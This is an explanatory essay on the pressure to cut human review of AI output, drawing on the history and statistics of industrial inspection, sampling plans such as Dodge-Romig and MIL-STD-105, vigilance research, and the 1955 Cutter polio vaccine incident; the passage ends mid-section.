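# Economic pressure to reduce human review of AI output, and what industrial quality control teaches about it

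## Inspection, human review and how many defects people miss

Quality control aims to keep faulty products from reaching the people who use them. Its oldest method is inspection, which means examining a finished item to decide whether to accept it. *The History of Quality in Industry* (Kolb and Hoover, 2012) describes how factory managers set up inspection departments to check products before they reached customers, once products had grown complicated and jobs specialised. Inspection takes labour, and its cost grows with output, so manufacturers have spent a century looking for ways to do less of it.

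Companies that use AI systems now face the cost of inspection, as manufacturers do. An AI system can write a program, a letter or a decision on an insurance claim in minutes, and each additional one costs very little, but a person still needs time to read it. When output multiplies and the number of readers does not, the obvious thing to cut is human review, in which a person examines an AI system's output before it takes effect and has the power to stop it. Human review is inspection applied to a new kind of product, and the vocabulary of industrial inspection fits it well enough.

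The detection rate is the share of defective items that a checker, human or machine, catches. An escape is a defective item that passes every check and reaches the user. A false rejection is the opposite mistake, a good item that the checker turns away. If a company makes N items, a share p of them is defective, and one check has detection rate d, then

escapes = N × p × (1 − d).

Review can shrink in four ways, and each changes d differently.

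- The company checks fewer items. Nobody catches anything in an unchecked item, so a reviewer who finds 80% of defects but sees a random half of the items finds 40% overall.
- The reviewer spends less time on each item. Every item still gets a look, but a worse one.
- A machine does the checking. The detection rate is now the machine's, and any person who stays on is there to mind the machine.
- A person signs off without having examined the item enough to find a fault. This is nominal review. Detection drops to nearly nothing while the records go on showing that a human approved everything.

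Checking fewer items and handing the check to a machine are decisions that usually get written down. But reviewers can also start to read hurriedly, or approve items without really reviewing them, when nobody has decided that they should. Neither change will show up in a count of approvals.

Factories often inspected every item but never caught every defect, so comparing all four with a past of perfect human review would be misleading.

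### What full inspection catches

The best-known figure in quality control is that inspecting every item finds about 80% of defects. Quality managers attribute it to Joseph Juran, who wrote the *Quality Control Handbook* (1951). The quality manager of a small electronics firm, posting as RCW, asked where Juran had said it in *100% Inspection*, a thread on a forum for practitioners, and nobody could supply a reference. One reply said the figure came from a study of complicated circuit boards and objected that it has no bearing on an inspector who only has to see whether a refrigerator is red. Lean Journey's *100% Final Inspection is Not 100% Accurate*, a post on a manufacturing blog, gives Juran's figure as about 87%. Juran did publish an article on inspectors' errors in 1935, so he could have been the source. The 80% figure is close to research findings, but without a traceable source it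 is best treated as trade lore.

The same blog gives Juran's formula for an inspector's accuracy, which divides the number of true defects the inspector found by that number plus the number a second inspection found among those the first missed. The formula overestimates accuracy because the second inspection also misses defects. If there are 100 defects and the inspector finds 80, an equally good checker finds 16 of the remaining 20. The formula then gives 80/96, or 83%, instead of the true 80%, because it omits the four defects that both missed.

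Better evidence comes from *Visual inspection* (2012), a review of research since the 1950s by Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014) summarises the review's findings that error rates of 20% to 30% are common, that inspectors miss defects more often than they reject good items, and that there is no defect that every inspector catches. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues) credits the 20–30% range to work that Drury and Fox published in 1975, so it is not a recent measurement either. An error rate can include false rejections, so it is not exactly one minus the detection rate, but because most errors are misses, the range is roughly in line with Juran's 80% detection rate.

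Error rates vary widely around the average. For the simplest accept-or-reject tasks, See and colleagues cite a minimum of one error in a thousand. For liquid penetrant testing, which uses dye to make surface cracks visible to an inspector, they cite detection of around 50%. Leach and Morris (1998) found error rates in underwater weld inspection of 47% for close visual inspection and 24% for a magnetic method. Accuracy can also vary widely within one task. In an experiment at US weapons sites, inspectors who had been trained to 90% accuracy examined small foil tabs from safety-critical components, spending about a minute on each. In See's preliminary results, their accuracy ranged from about 10% for some types of defect to 90% for others.

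Some published error rates look far better than these, but they may be shares of all items checked rather than of the defective ones. A report from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, mentions that human error occurs in 3.5–4% of all medical imaging studies. Readers with that error rate could still miss a large part of the disease, because most images show none. Similarly, a checker who approves every item in a batch with 1% defects is wrong only 1% of the time but detects none of the defects. The same report describes flaws at two nuclear plants, Shearon Harris and Palisades, that examiners missed even though they had the evidence in front of them. The flaws were plain to see when people went back to the recorded ultrasound data.

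Adding a second inspector is the usual remedy for missed defects, but it helps less when both inspectors tend to miss the same ones. If two inspectors each catch 80% and their misses are unrelated, the pair catches 1 − 0.2², or 96%, and three catch more than 99%. (One participant in RCW's thread multiplies 0.8 by 0.8 and concludes that a second inspector lowers detection to 64%, but that is the chance that both catch a defect, and only one of them needs to.) Suppose instead that 88 of 100 defects are of an easy type that inspectors catch 90% of the time, and 12 are of a hard type that they catch 10% of the time. One inspector still finds about 80, but two together miss about 11, compared with the four expected if their misses were unrelated. Nearly all of the 11 are of the hard type. Each inspector also counts on the other to find the fault. The participant in RCW's thread attributes this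 point to W. Edwards Deming, the statistician who taught quality control in post-war Japan.

Hiring better inspectors is hard because it is difficult to predict who will be good at the job. See and colleagues describe seven studies with more than 1,000 American airport security officers, who differed greatly in how well they found threats in X-ray images of bags. Tests of visual search, spatial reasoning, general intelligence and eyesight, alone or combined, explained no more than 4% of the variation in accuracy.

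### Attention over a watch

A detection rate measured in the first ten minutes of a shift will not hold for the rest of it. The Royal Air Force learned this during the Second World War. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a 2025 review, the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why radar operators in aircraft were missing German submarines. Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job, in which volunteers watched a clock hand that moved in regular steps and pressed a button when it jumped two steps at once. The hand did this about 12 times per half-hour in the version that Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* describes. A session usually lasted two hours.

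Detection fell markedly after the first half-hour and stayed low. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of later work, reports that a half-hour break, an interruption such as a telephone call, or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline. Urging people to pay more attention had no effect, which suggests that managers who respond to a missed defect with a memo asking reviewers to be careful are unlikely to improve detection.

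Psychologists still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory, the standard framework, distinguishes sensitivity from the criterion. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell a defective item from a good one, and the criterion is how much evidence the person demands before calling something a defect. Lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion both lead to more misses, but only a stricter criterion also leads to fewer false alarms. The earliest studies to apply the theory, in 1963, reached different conclusions. Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion, while Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies found losses of sensitivity in most of the conditions it covered. Klein and Feltmate report that researchers have recently challenged that conclusion, partly because when people look away or daydream for a while, their data resemble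 both a loss of sensitivity and a stricter criterion.

These findings may not fully apply to real factories. Embrey (1976), in a thesis on industrial inspection, noted a controversy over this and expected the effect mainly where the work is long and dull and defects are rare and irregular. Mackworth's volunteers also had to catch a passing event, whereas a part on a bench or a page of code stays put until the inspector has finished. See and colleagues nonetheless pass on a recommended limit of two hours for continuous visual inspection, which seems long compared with Mackworth's half-hour. They also warn that when a machine takes over the search for defects, the person's job can change from actively looking to passively supervising, perhaps with an occasional spot check, and the loss of attention may then get worse.

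### Rare defects

People also miss more defects when defects are rare, a problem that rest breaks do not address. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search images in a simulated airport baggage screening task and varied how often a target was present. The volunteers missed about 7% of targets when half of the images held one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when about one in a hundred did. Unlike Mackworth's volunteers, they could look at each image for as long as they liked.

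Part of the explanation is that "no" is usually the right answer when defects are rare. If a faint mark is four times as likely to appear on a defective item as on a good one, and half of all items are defective, an item with the mark has an 80% chance of being defective. If only one item in a hundred is defective, the chance falls to about 4%. An inspector who has absorbed the base rate, even without knowing it, will ignore the mark. People also search less as targets become rarer. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers fixate on fewer of the objects in each image and decide "no" sooner.

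Experts doing their real jobs also seem to miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 breast radiologists. They spread these over nine months to keep cancer at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. In the laboratory, all six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

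Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect. The two readings differed in place and purpose as well as in how common cancer was, so something about the laboratory could have made the readers more accurate. Evans and colleagues answer that motivation, if anything, should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. The 30% also doesn't estimate how much screening misses in general, because the researchers deliberately included some mammograms that an earlier reader had wrongly passed. The important result is the gap between two readings of the same images, which is in the same direction as in the laboratory research.

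People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are even rarer. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs used data from a game in which players hunt for prohibited items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players are not professionals, and they had little chance to learn what an ultra-rare item looks like, but a reviewer also has little chance to learn what a fault looks like if it occurs once in a thousand items.

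Attempts to reduce these misses have had modest success. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many misses in such experiments came from answering too fast, and that people made far fewer of these errors when they could correct their last answer. Letting reviewers undo a decision may therefore help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven manipulations that Wolfe and others tried, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. The only one that helped people detect more rare targets was giving them short bursts of searching in which targets were common and they got feedback. This also increased false alarms.

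As a process improves and produces fewer defects, its human inspector misses a larger share of them. The table applies the miss rates from the 2005 experiment to batches of 10,000 items.

| Share defective | Defects | Miss rate | Caught | Escapes | Items examined per defect caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 7% | 4,650 | 350 | 2 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 16% | 840 | 160 | 12 |
| 1% | 100 | 30% | 70 | 30 | 143 |

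Customers are still better off with the better process, since escapes fall from 350 to 30, but they gain less than the producer might expect. Cutting defects tenfold, from 10% to 1%, cuts escapes only about fivefold, while the cost of catching each defect rises steeply. This creates the pressure to drop inspection, which is not foolish. See and colleagues note that human detection becomes ineffective at defect rates of one in a million, and that manufacturers then monitor the process for signs of drift instead. Telephone engineers had already begun to inspect samples instead of whole batches in the 1920s, and Deming later worked out when checking every item pays for itself.

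None of these experiments tested people reading code or insurance files. Reviewing a code change requires following its logic as well as spotting visible flaws, so the size of the effect could well differ. But reviewers have the same reason to expect no defect as the people in the experiments did, because someone whose last 200 approvals caused no trouble has good grounds to expect the same of the next one.

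### When detection falls from 80% to 60%

Suppose an inspector checks 10,000 items, of which 1% are defective, and catches 80% of the defects. Of the 100 defective items, 20 escape, making up about 0.2% of what the company ships. If detection falls to 60% because the shift is longer or the pace is faster, 40 escape. Detection has dropped by a quarter, but escapes have doubled. The better the inspector was to begin with, the smaller the drop needed to double escapes. A fall from 95% to 90% is enough.

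False rejections also put pressure on inspectors. If the inspector wrongly rejects just 1% of the good items, that makes 99 false rejections against 80 real catches, so most complaints about the inspector's strictness will be justified. Embrey pointed out that workers whose output is rejected too often can pressure the inspector, even without overt threats. In *The Illusion Of Quality*, Scazzero and Longenecker tested inspectors at an electronics company, found that they accepted a high proportion of electrical connections that they should have rejected, and traced the problem to deficiencies in management.

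The company may well also mistake the change for an improvement in the process, because its inspection log used to list 80 defects per batch and now lists 60. Complaints from users would eventually correct this impression, if users notice the defects and trace them to their source. A quicker check is to plant items with known faults in the normal flow of work and count how many the inspectors catch. Evans and colleagues did this, and they suggest making it a routine audit. Planted faults are more useful for measuring detection than for raising it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested them as a way to raise detection and found that they did no better than having two people read each case.

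## Telephone factories and military buyers: from checking everything to sampling

Western Electric, the manufacturing arm of the Bell System, made nearly all the equipment for the Bell telephone companies at its Hawthorne Works outside Chicago. Around 1928 the plant employed more than 40,000 people, and about one in eight of them, 5,200, worked in the quality department. These figures come from *A History of Managing for Quality in the United States* (Juran, 1995). Juran had worked at the plant since the mid-1920s. *The Hawthorne Works* (Weber, 2002) describes central inspection sites at the ends of the production lines and reports the company's boast that the plant made 43,000 varieties of telephone apparatus.

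Juran traces inspection departments like this one to Frederick Taylor's scientific management, which took planning away from supervisors and workers and gave it to engineers. Output rose but quality suffered, so factory managers moved the inspectors out of the production departments and put them under a chief inspector. When a bad item reached a customer, senior managers commonly asked the chief inspector why it had got out, and less often asked the production manager why it had been made that way.

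Hawthorne's inspectors already sampled a great deal, but by rule of thumb, with no theory of the risks. Factories of the period commonly sampled raw materials and half-finished goods and inspected every finished item. In 1926 a team from Bell Telephone Laboratories, the group's research arm, came to Hawthorne with proposals for using statistics in inspection. One was the control chart, which Walter Shewhart had devised two years earlier. Another was to base sampling on probability theory, which Harold Dodge and Harry Romig later did.

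### Shewhart's control chart

Shewhart, a physicist, described the chart in a memo of 16 May 1924 (Hindle, 2024, *Shewhart's Great Discovery*). The memo was one page long, and about a third of it was a hand-drawn diagram, according to a biography on the management website Managers-net. The chart is a tool of process control, which means measuring the process that makes the items and correcting it when it drifts, instead of sorting the finished items.

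Shewhart (1931), in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, distinguished two sources of variation. He asked readers to write the letter *a* several times and try to make every copy the same. Nobody can, because the paper is rough, the pencil lead is uneven, and there are many other small influences that nobody could list. These are chance causes, which belong to the process and scatter its results over a range that stays about the same from day to day. An assignable cause is something specific that has changed, such as a worn tool or an untrained operator. Shewhart called a process controlled when past experience lets people predict, within limits, how it will vary. A controlled process isn't necessarily a good one, since a machine that steadily turns out 4% defective parts is in control.

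Suppose an inspector examines 600 parts from that machine every day. On average 24 of them, or 4%, are defective, and chance moves the daily figure up and down. The usual measure of this spread is the standard deviation, or sigma. For a defect rate p and samples of n items, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.04 × 0.96/600), or 0.8 percentage points. Shewhart drew limits three standard deviations above and below the average, which in this example are 6.4% and 1.6%. A day with 30 defective parts, or 5%, falls well inside the limits, and the right response is to leave the machine alone, but a day with 39, or 6.5%, falls outside. Shewhart wrote beside such a point in the 1924 diagram that it "indicates trouble".

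A point outside the limits starts a search for an assignable cause, and the supervisor can stop the process and adjust it. If the cause isn't obvious, the procedure in Western Electric's handbook for its own staff, first published in 1956, is to split the figures by operator, machine, shift or supplier until the disturbance shows up in one of them.

The limits are set at three sigma to balance the risk of looking for an assignable cause that doesn't exist against the risk of missing one that does. Chance alone puts a point outside three-sigma limits about three times in a thousand. With two-sigma limits it would happen about one time in twenty, and engineers would spend much of their time on false alarms. But wide limits are slow to reveal small changes. If the machine's defect rate rises from 4% to 4.8%, a daily sample will cross the upper limit only about once a month. Western Electric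 therefore added three tests for runs of points on the same side of the average: two out of three beyond two sigma, four out of five beyond one sigma, and eight in a row at any distance.

The handbook also warns that when the level on a chart of the percentage defective shifts, either the process has changed or the inspectors are "not calling the same things defective as before".

Hawthorne's managers had little use for the chart. Juran, who was 21 when the Bell team arrived, called the chart a delightful device for which there was no need, and thought Shewhart completely ignorant of how factories worked. In Juran's later account, the plant had more basic problems. Each department housed a single type of machine, so half-finished parts piled up and clogged the transport between departments. Planners had no concept of measuring how much a process varied, and most gauges could only sort good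 parts from bad. Production departments worked to meet schedules, raise output and keep up piecework earnings, and left quality to the inspectors.

Accounts of the chart's reception differ. According to *Introduction Historical Background*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, the production divisions adopted Shewhart's methods soon after Bell staff validated them. But Juran was there, and Managers-net quotes a recollection that one could walk through Hawthorne without seeing a control chart, so slow adoption is more believable. Bonnie Small, who worked in quality at Hawthorne, did much to revive the charts in the 1950s, and by the 1960s the company kept about 5,000 of them.

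Sampling probably spread faster because it did not require changes to production. The inspection department already took samples, and the new tables changed only how many pieces an inspector picked and what happened next.

### Dodge and Romig's sampling plans

Sampling inspection means accepting or rejecting a whole batch of items, called a lot, based on the defects found in a random sample of it. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), Dodge and Romig set out to protect the buyer from bad lots at the least inspection expense. Their *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941) made the tables that the Bell System had been using since about 1927 generally available.

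In the basic procedure, the inspector takes n items at random from a lot of N. If no more than c are defective, the lot passes. Otherwise, the inspector checks every remaining item, which is called screening. Either way, good items replace any defective ones found. In double sampling, if the first result is borderline, the inspector takes a second sample before deciding whether to screen.

Buyers could choose between two kinds of protection. The first, which dates from 1924, applies to single lots. The buyer names an intolerable share of defective items, and the plan gives a lot that bad only a one-in-ten chance of passing. The second, the average outgoing quality limit, dates from 1927 and applies to the long run. It is the highest average share of defective items that a sampling plan will let through, whatever the incoming quality.

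Many combinations of n and c give the same protection, so Dodge and Romig picked the one with the least total inspection, counting both the samples and the screening of failed lots. In one of their examples, lots of 1,000 come from a process that normally runs at 0.45% defective, and the buyer wants a lot with 3% defective to pass no more than one time in ten. A sample of 75 with no defects allowed meets that requirement, but 28.7% of ordinary lots would fail it, and screening them brings the average to 340 items inspected per lot. A sample of 325 with six defects allowed hardly ever fails an ordinary lot, but it requires 325 inspections every time. The plan with the least inspection is a sample of 170 with two defects allowed, which averages 205 items per lot.

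Dodge and Romig attached conditions to sampling. The items in a lot should come from essentially the same production conditions, and the tables work best where production is large and more or less continuous. The test must leave the item usable, since some lots will need testing in full. Sampling may not be suitable for a characteristic that is vital to the product's function if checking every item is feasible. They also assumed in their calculations that inspectors never overlook a defect.

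### What a sampling plan lets through

The average outgoing quality (AOQ) is the share of defective items left after inspection. Let p be the share that comes in and Pa the chance that a lot is accepted. If screening removes every defect, the only ones left are in the unexamined part of accepted lots, so

AOQ = Pa × p × (N − n)/N.

Suppose an inspector draws a sample of n = 50 from each lot of N = 1,000 and accepts the lot if the sample has at most one defect. If the defect rate is p, the chance of finding zero or one defects is (1 − p)^50 + 50p(1 − p)^49. When p is 1%, this is 0.605 + 0.306, or about 0.91, and the average outgoing quality is 0.91 × 0.01 × 0.95, or about 0.87%. The inspector examines 50 items in every lot and the other 950 in about 9% of lots, which averages 135 items per lot instead of 1,000. The table gives the same calculation for other defect rates.

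| Defective coming in | Lots accepted on the sample | Items inspected per lot | Defective going out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 97% | 75 | 0.46% |
| 1% | 91% | 135 | 0.87% |
| 2% | 74% | 301 | 1.40% |
| 3.2% | 52% | 504 | 1.59% |
| 5% | 28% | 735 | 1.33% |
| 10% | 3% | 968 | 0.32% |

The last column peaks at about 1.6%, when about 3.2% of incoming items are defective. This peak is the plan's average outgoing quality limit. When the incoming defect rate is higher than that, the outgoing rate falls, because nearly every lot fails and gets screened.

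When 1% of items are defective, the plan saves more than 86% of the inspection work, but almost nine of every ten defects get through. Full inspection by people who catch 80% of defects would let through two of every ten.

The reason is a relation that Girshick (1948) uses in *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production* to calculate the amount of inspection. The share of items inspected equals 1 − AOQ/p, where p is the share of items that are defective before inspection and AOQ (average outgoing quality) is the share still defective afterward. The same formula gives the share of defects removed, so at 1% defective, the inspector looks at 13.5% of the items and removes 13.5% of the defects. If every lot is equally good, an hour of sampling therefore finds no more defects than an hour of inspecting every item.

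Sampling works better when lots differ in quality, because it concentrates inspection on the bad ones. Suppose that of 100 lots, 95 are 0.5% defective and five are 10% defective. Under the same plan, the inspectors examine about 12% of all items and remove about 53% of all defects. They catch nearly all of the 500 defects in the bad lots but only about 36 of the 475 in the good ones.

Satterthwaite and Grad, who worked for General Electric, pointed out in *The Choice of Lot Inspection Plans on the Basis of Cost* that inspection would have no use if every lot were of normal quality. The buyer could accept every lot unexamined if normal quality was good enough, and refuse every lot if it wasn't. Their formula for the cheapest plan therefore requires an estimate of how likely the next lot is to be substandard, which they suggested getting by asking what odds one would bet on it. They allowed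 that some inspection is worthwhile even where the formula doesn't justify it, because it puts pressure on the supplier to improve.

Dodge and Romig saw the same pressure inside the Bell System. Under the plan in the table, a department whose defect rate rises from 0.5% to 3.2% causes nearly seven times as much inspection. They reported that the threat of screening pushed departments to control quality during production to avoid high inspection costs.

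The guarantee of 1.6% depends on inspectors who miss nothing, and the experiments on visual inspection found that such inspectors are rare. If inspectors catch 80% of defects, more bad lots pass because some defects in the sample go unnoticed, and the screened lots still contain a fifth of their defects. About 2.5% of outgoing items are defective when 5% of incoming items are, and about 4% when 20% are. The outgoing share keeps rising as the input gets worse, so there is no longer a useful limit.

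Output can also be very uneven even when its average defect rate stays within a limit. Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz, who designed sampling plans for items that arrive in a continuous stream, claimed that even Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being from physics, could not push the average above their limit. Girshick agreed, but replied that the demon could still arrange the defects so that some stretches were very bad. By then, the US Census Bureau was using a similar plan for clerical work, to control errors in coding and punching cards.

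*Using Double Sampling Inspection in a Manufacturing Plant* (1942) reports that Western Electric had used the Bell tables for about fifteen years, and that they reduced inspection costs and scrap without harming existing quality. This is the company's own judgement, and the paper's summary gives no figures. The count of 5,200 quality staff at Hawthorne dates from two years after the Bell team arrived, so it can't serve as a baseline. No matching count for the 1930s seems to survive, nor any record of how many defective parts got past inspection before and after the change. The tables probably saved labour, given the arithmetic of sampling and how long the company kept using them. The claim about quality is harder to assess, because a plant that inspects less also finds fewer of its own defects.

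### Wartime buyers and the acceptable quality level

Few other American companies followed. By 1937 only a dozen or so mass-production industries were using statistical quality control in normal operation, according to *Introduction Historical Background*. The Second World War changed that, because the armed forces were buying enormous quantities of goods and had too few inspectors.

Military contracts usually went to the lowest bidder, and government inspectors then checked what arrived, often every unit. Juran describes how the inspection forces expanded hugely during the war and had serious trouble recruiting, training and keeping people. For some goods, full inspection was impossible. NIST, the American standards institute, gives the example of bullets, since testing them all would leave none to ship, but skipping the tests might be disastrous in battle.

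The armed forces were already sampling by rule of thumb when they turned to Bell Laboratories for something better. *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982) credits Dodge, Romig and their colleague G. D. Edwards with the largest contributions from Bell. After the war, the Army Ordnance tables of 1942 led to a military standard, MIL-STD-105, which went through versions A to E.

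Dodge and Romig's tables at Bell started from the worst quality that the buyer could tolerate. The military's Ordnance tables started instead from an acceptable quality level, a share of defective items at which nearly all of a supplier's lots would pass. In version D of the standard, from 1963, a lot exactly at this level had about an 89% to 99% chance of being accepted, depending on the plan. Version D became by far the most popular set of sampling plans in the United States. Brown and Rutemiller, in *A Cost Analysis of Sampling Inspection under Military Standard 105D*, cite an estimate that more than 13,000 industrial plants in the Western world used it as buyers or sellers.

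There is little evidence of how wartime sampling affected defect rates. *Introduction Historical Background* calls statistical methods instrumental in ensuring the quality of war goods and mentions that American output of military aircraft rose from 6,000 in 1940 to 85,000 in 1943, but those figures don't show how many aircraft were faulty. Juran gave a less favourable account, in which the coveted Army-Navy "E" award went to contractors for delivering on schedule and most of the statistical programmes concentrated on the tools more than on results. When the government contracts ended, companies found that most of these programmes did not pay for themselves and made wholesale cuts.

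That is not a fair test of the methods either, because goods were so scarce after the war that manufacturers could sell almost anything, so better quality earned them very little.

### Rules that follow the supplier's record

The most interesting part of MIL-STD-105 is what happens between lots. A supplier starts on normal inspection, and the results of recent lots then move it to a stricter or a lighter regime. Brown and Rutemiller (1974), in *Tables for Determining Expected Cost Per Unit under MIL-STD-105D Single Sampling Schemes*, set out the rules of version D. Reduced inspection, which uses a much smaller sample, had four conditions:

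- The buyer has accepted ten lots in a row.
- The total number of defects in the samples from those ten lots is no higher than a limit in the standard.
- Production is continuous.
- The responsible authority considers reduced inspection desirable.

A supplier could lose this status on a single lot. If the smaller sample contained more than a set number of defects, normal inspection resumed with the next lot, even if the current lot was good enough to accept. If the buyer rejected two of the latest five lots under normal inspection, the buyer switched to tightened inspection, usually with the same sample size but fewer defects allowed. Normal inspection resumed after five accepted lots in a row. After ten lots in a row under tightened inspection, sampling had to stop until the supplier acted to improve quality.

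Because of the limit on total defects, a supplier can qualify easily for reduced inspection only if its defect rate is well below the acceptable quality level set in the contract. In Brown and Rutemiller's example, that level is 1.5%, lots contain 400 items, and the inspector samples 50 and allows two defects. Over ten lots, a supplier running at exactly 1.5% would average 7.5 defects in the 500 sampled items, but the limit for reduced inspection is three. Even after ten acceptances in a row, such a supplier has only about a 9% chance of qualifying at the first opportunity.

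Brown and Rutemiller also modelled what happens in the long run. The table gives their results for this sample size and acceptable quality level.

| Supplier's defect rate | Average sample per lot | Lots rejected | Average number of lots before sampling must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375% | 21 | 0.0% | more than 2 billion |
| 1.125% | 33 | 1.0% | 12,457 |
| 1.5% | 42 | 3.5% | 922 |
| 2.25% | 49 | 14.2% | 76 |
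| 3% | 50 | 29.1% | 29 |
| 4.5% | 50 | 56.2% | 16 |

Very good suppliers get less than half the inspection that bad ones do, but the buyer still checks about 20 items per lot however good the record is, and so has some chance of noticing if the supplier gets worse. The main penalty for a supplier with twice the acceptable level of defects is that the buyer returns nearly a third of its lots and soon stops sampling altogether.

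A weakness of these rules is that suppliers earn lighter inspection through a record the inspectors themselves produce. Suppose the supplier in the example still has a defect rate of 1.5%, but the inspector catches only 60% of the defects in each sample. The rate then appears to be 0.9%, and the supplier's chance of qualifying after ten accepted lots rises from 9% to about 38%. Poor inspection therefore tends to lead to less inspection, and the rules include no check on whether the inspector can still find faults.

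Brown and Rutemiller also estimated the scheme's cost, using invented but plausible figures. Lots contain 100 items, and the defect rate and the acceptable quality level are both 4%. Inspecting an item costs $1.80 in a sample and $1.20 in a full screening, where the work is more efficient. A defective item costs $10 to replace if an inspector finds it and $30 if it turns up later in production. Full inspection then costs $1.60 per item made, and the military scheme costs $1.36, even though it lets through about 3.2 of the four defective items in an average lot. Replacing those items later accounts for about 70% of the scheme's cost.

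On the same figures, no inspection at all would cost only $1.20 per item, which is 4% of $30. The extra 16 cents for sampling is best seen as insurance against the supplier suddenly getting much worse. It has almost no benefit while the supplier's defect rate stays at 4%.

### Accepting only on zero defects

Buyers came to dislike the acceptable quality level, partly because of its name. A supplier whose contract specifies 1% can reasonably conclude that the buyer has agreed to pay for one bad item in a hundred, and will see little reason to do better. Reduced inspection gave suppliers some reward for beating the level, but the contract did not require them to beat it.

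The level is also a poor guide to how well the buyer is protected. Western Electric pointed out that the same plan could go by three names. As a "1% AQL" plan, it usually accepts lots that are 1% defective. As an "8% LTPD" plan (for lot tolerance per cent defective), it gives a lot that is 8% defective only a small chance of passing, one in ten by Dodge and Romig's convention. And if the inspectors screen every failed lot, it has an average outgoing quality limit of 2.5%. The plan does not guarantee that at most 1% of what arrives will be defective, though a buyer who sees only the first label might think it does.

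Even a small percentage of defective parts was a problem in products with many parts. If a device has 1,000 parts and each has a 0.1% chance of being defective, only about 37% of devices will have no defective part. Buyers of such products need defect rates far below 0.1%, and no sample of practical size can confirm rates that low. Deming objected to sampling finished lots in nearly all circumstances.

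One response was to allow no defects in the sample, which means setting c to zero. These zero-acceptance plans avoid the awkwardness of a contract that tolerates a stated number of bad items, but accepted lots can still contain defects. The sample of 75 in Dodge and Romig's example is a zero-acceptance plan, and it passes a lot with 3% defective one time in ten, the same rate as the sample of 170 with two defects allowed. However, it rejects more lots from a supplier running at 0.45% defective, accepting only 71% of them, compared with about 96% under the larger sample. To get 95% of its lots accepted under the zero-acceptance plan, the supplier would have to cut its defect rate to about 0.07%. A supplier that can't do this will have many lots rejected that are no worse than usual, which is why allowing two defects gave the least total inspection in Dodge and Romig's calculation.

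The US Defense Department adopted zero-acceptance sampling in MIL-STD-1916, issued in 1996. The standard also let suppliers submit evidence of effective process control instead of using the sampling plans, and encouraged them to do so. Sampling became the fallback for suppliers who could not show that their process was under control. Western Electric had taken a similar view forty years earlier. Its handbook said the most frequent mistake in sampling inspection was treating sampling as a substitute for process control.

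To save money, the department stopped supporting its own sampling standards and turned to civilian ones. ANSI/ASQ Z1.4, the American replacement for MIL-STD-105E, still uses the acceptable quality levels that the military standard had made popular. There is no well-known comparison of defect rates in military purchases before and after the change, so the case for accepting a lot only when its sample has no defects rests on the arithmetic and the incentive it gives suppliers.

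## The 1955 polio vaccine: a rare defect that sampling missed

The sampling plans of the Bell System and the armed forces suited defects that occurred in about one item in a hundred and usually cost little more than a replacement. In April 1955, American vaccine makers and their regulator relied on samples to rule out live virus in a polio vaccine that should have contained only killed virus, a much rarer and more dangerous defect. Some lots from Cutter Laboratories in Berkeley, California, passed their tests and gave children polio.

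### The outbreak

On 12 April 1955 researchers announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine had worked in a large field trial the year before. The same day, the government licensed six companies to make it. According to the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955), the agency heard on 25 April of a Chicago child who had become paralysed about a week after an injection of vaccine made by Cutter, one of the six companies. By the next evening it had five more reports, all from California, and on 27 April Cutter recalled its vaccine at the Surgeon General's request.

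About 400,000 people, mostly young schoolchildren, had received the vaccine by then. Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall (1956), in *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*, counted 204 cases of polio linked to it: 79 among the vaccinated, 105 in their families and 20 in the wider community. The disease paralysed 158 of these people and killed 11.

Other counts differ. *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare*, a later account of the investigation, gives 260 cases. Offit (2005), in *Companies, Courts, and the Cutter Case*, gives 200 people paralysed, 10 dead and 70,000 mild cases. *Current and next-generation formulation strategies for inactivated polio vaccines to lower costs* gives 164 paralysed and 220,000 infected. The totals for mild cases and infections must be estimates, because most people who catch polio never develop recognisable disease. Langmuir and colleagues'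 figures are provisional, but they are the easiest to check because they break the cases down by state, lot and date.

The evidence that the vaccine caused the outbreak is strong. The Public Health Service found 35 cases among children aged six to eight who received Cutter vaccine at school clinics, where it would have expected about five. In 43 of the 55 paralysed patients with complete records, paralysis began in the injected limb, a pattern also seen in monkeys injected with live virus. The cases also clustered by lot. Two lots, used for 44,000 injections in total, led to about 152 cases per 100,000 injections, counting infected contacts. Five other lots used in schools led to 12 to 15 per 100,000, and two led to none.

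### Extrapolating the kill rate

Vaccine makers grew the virus in monkey kidney tissue, filtered it, and kept it in warm formaldehyde for six days or more. Too little treatment left live virus, but too much destroyed the virus's ability to produce immunity. The statistician Paul Meier wrote in *The Biggest Public Health Experiment Ever* that this balance was harder to strike than it had first appeared.

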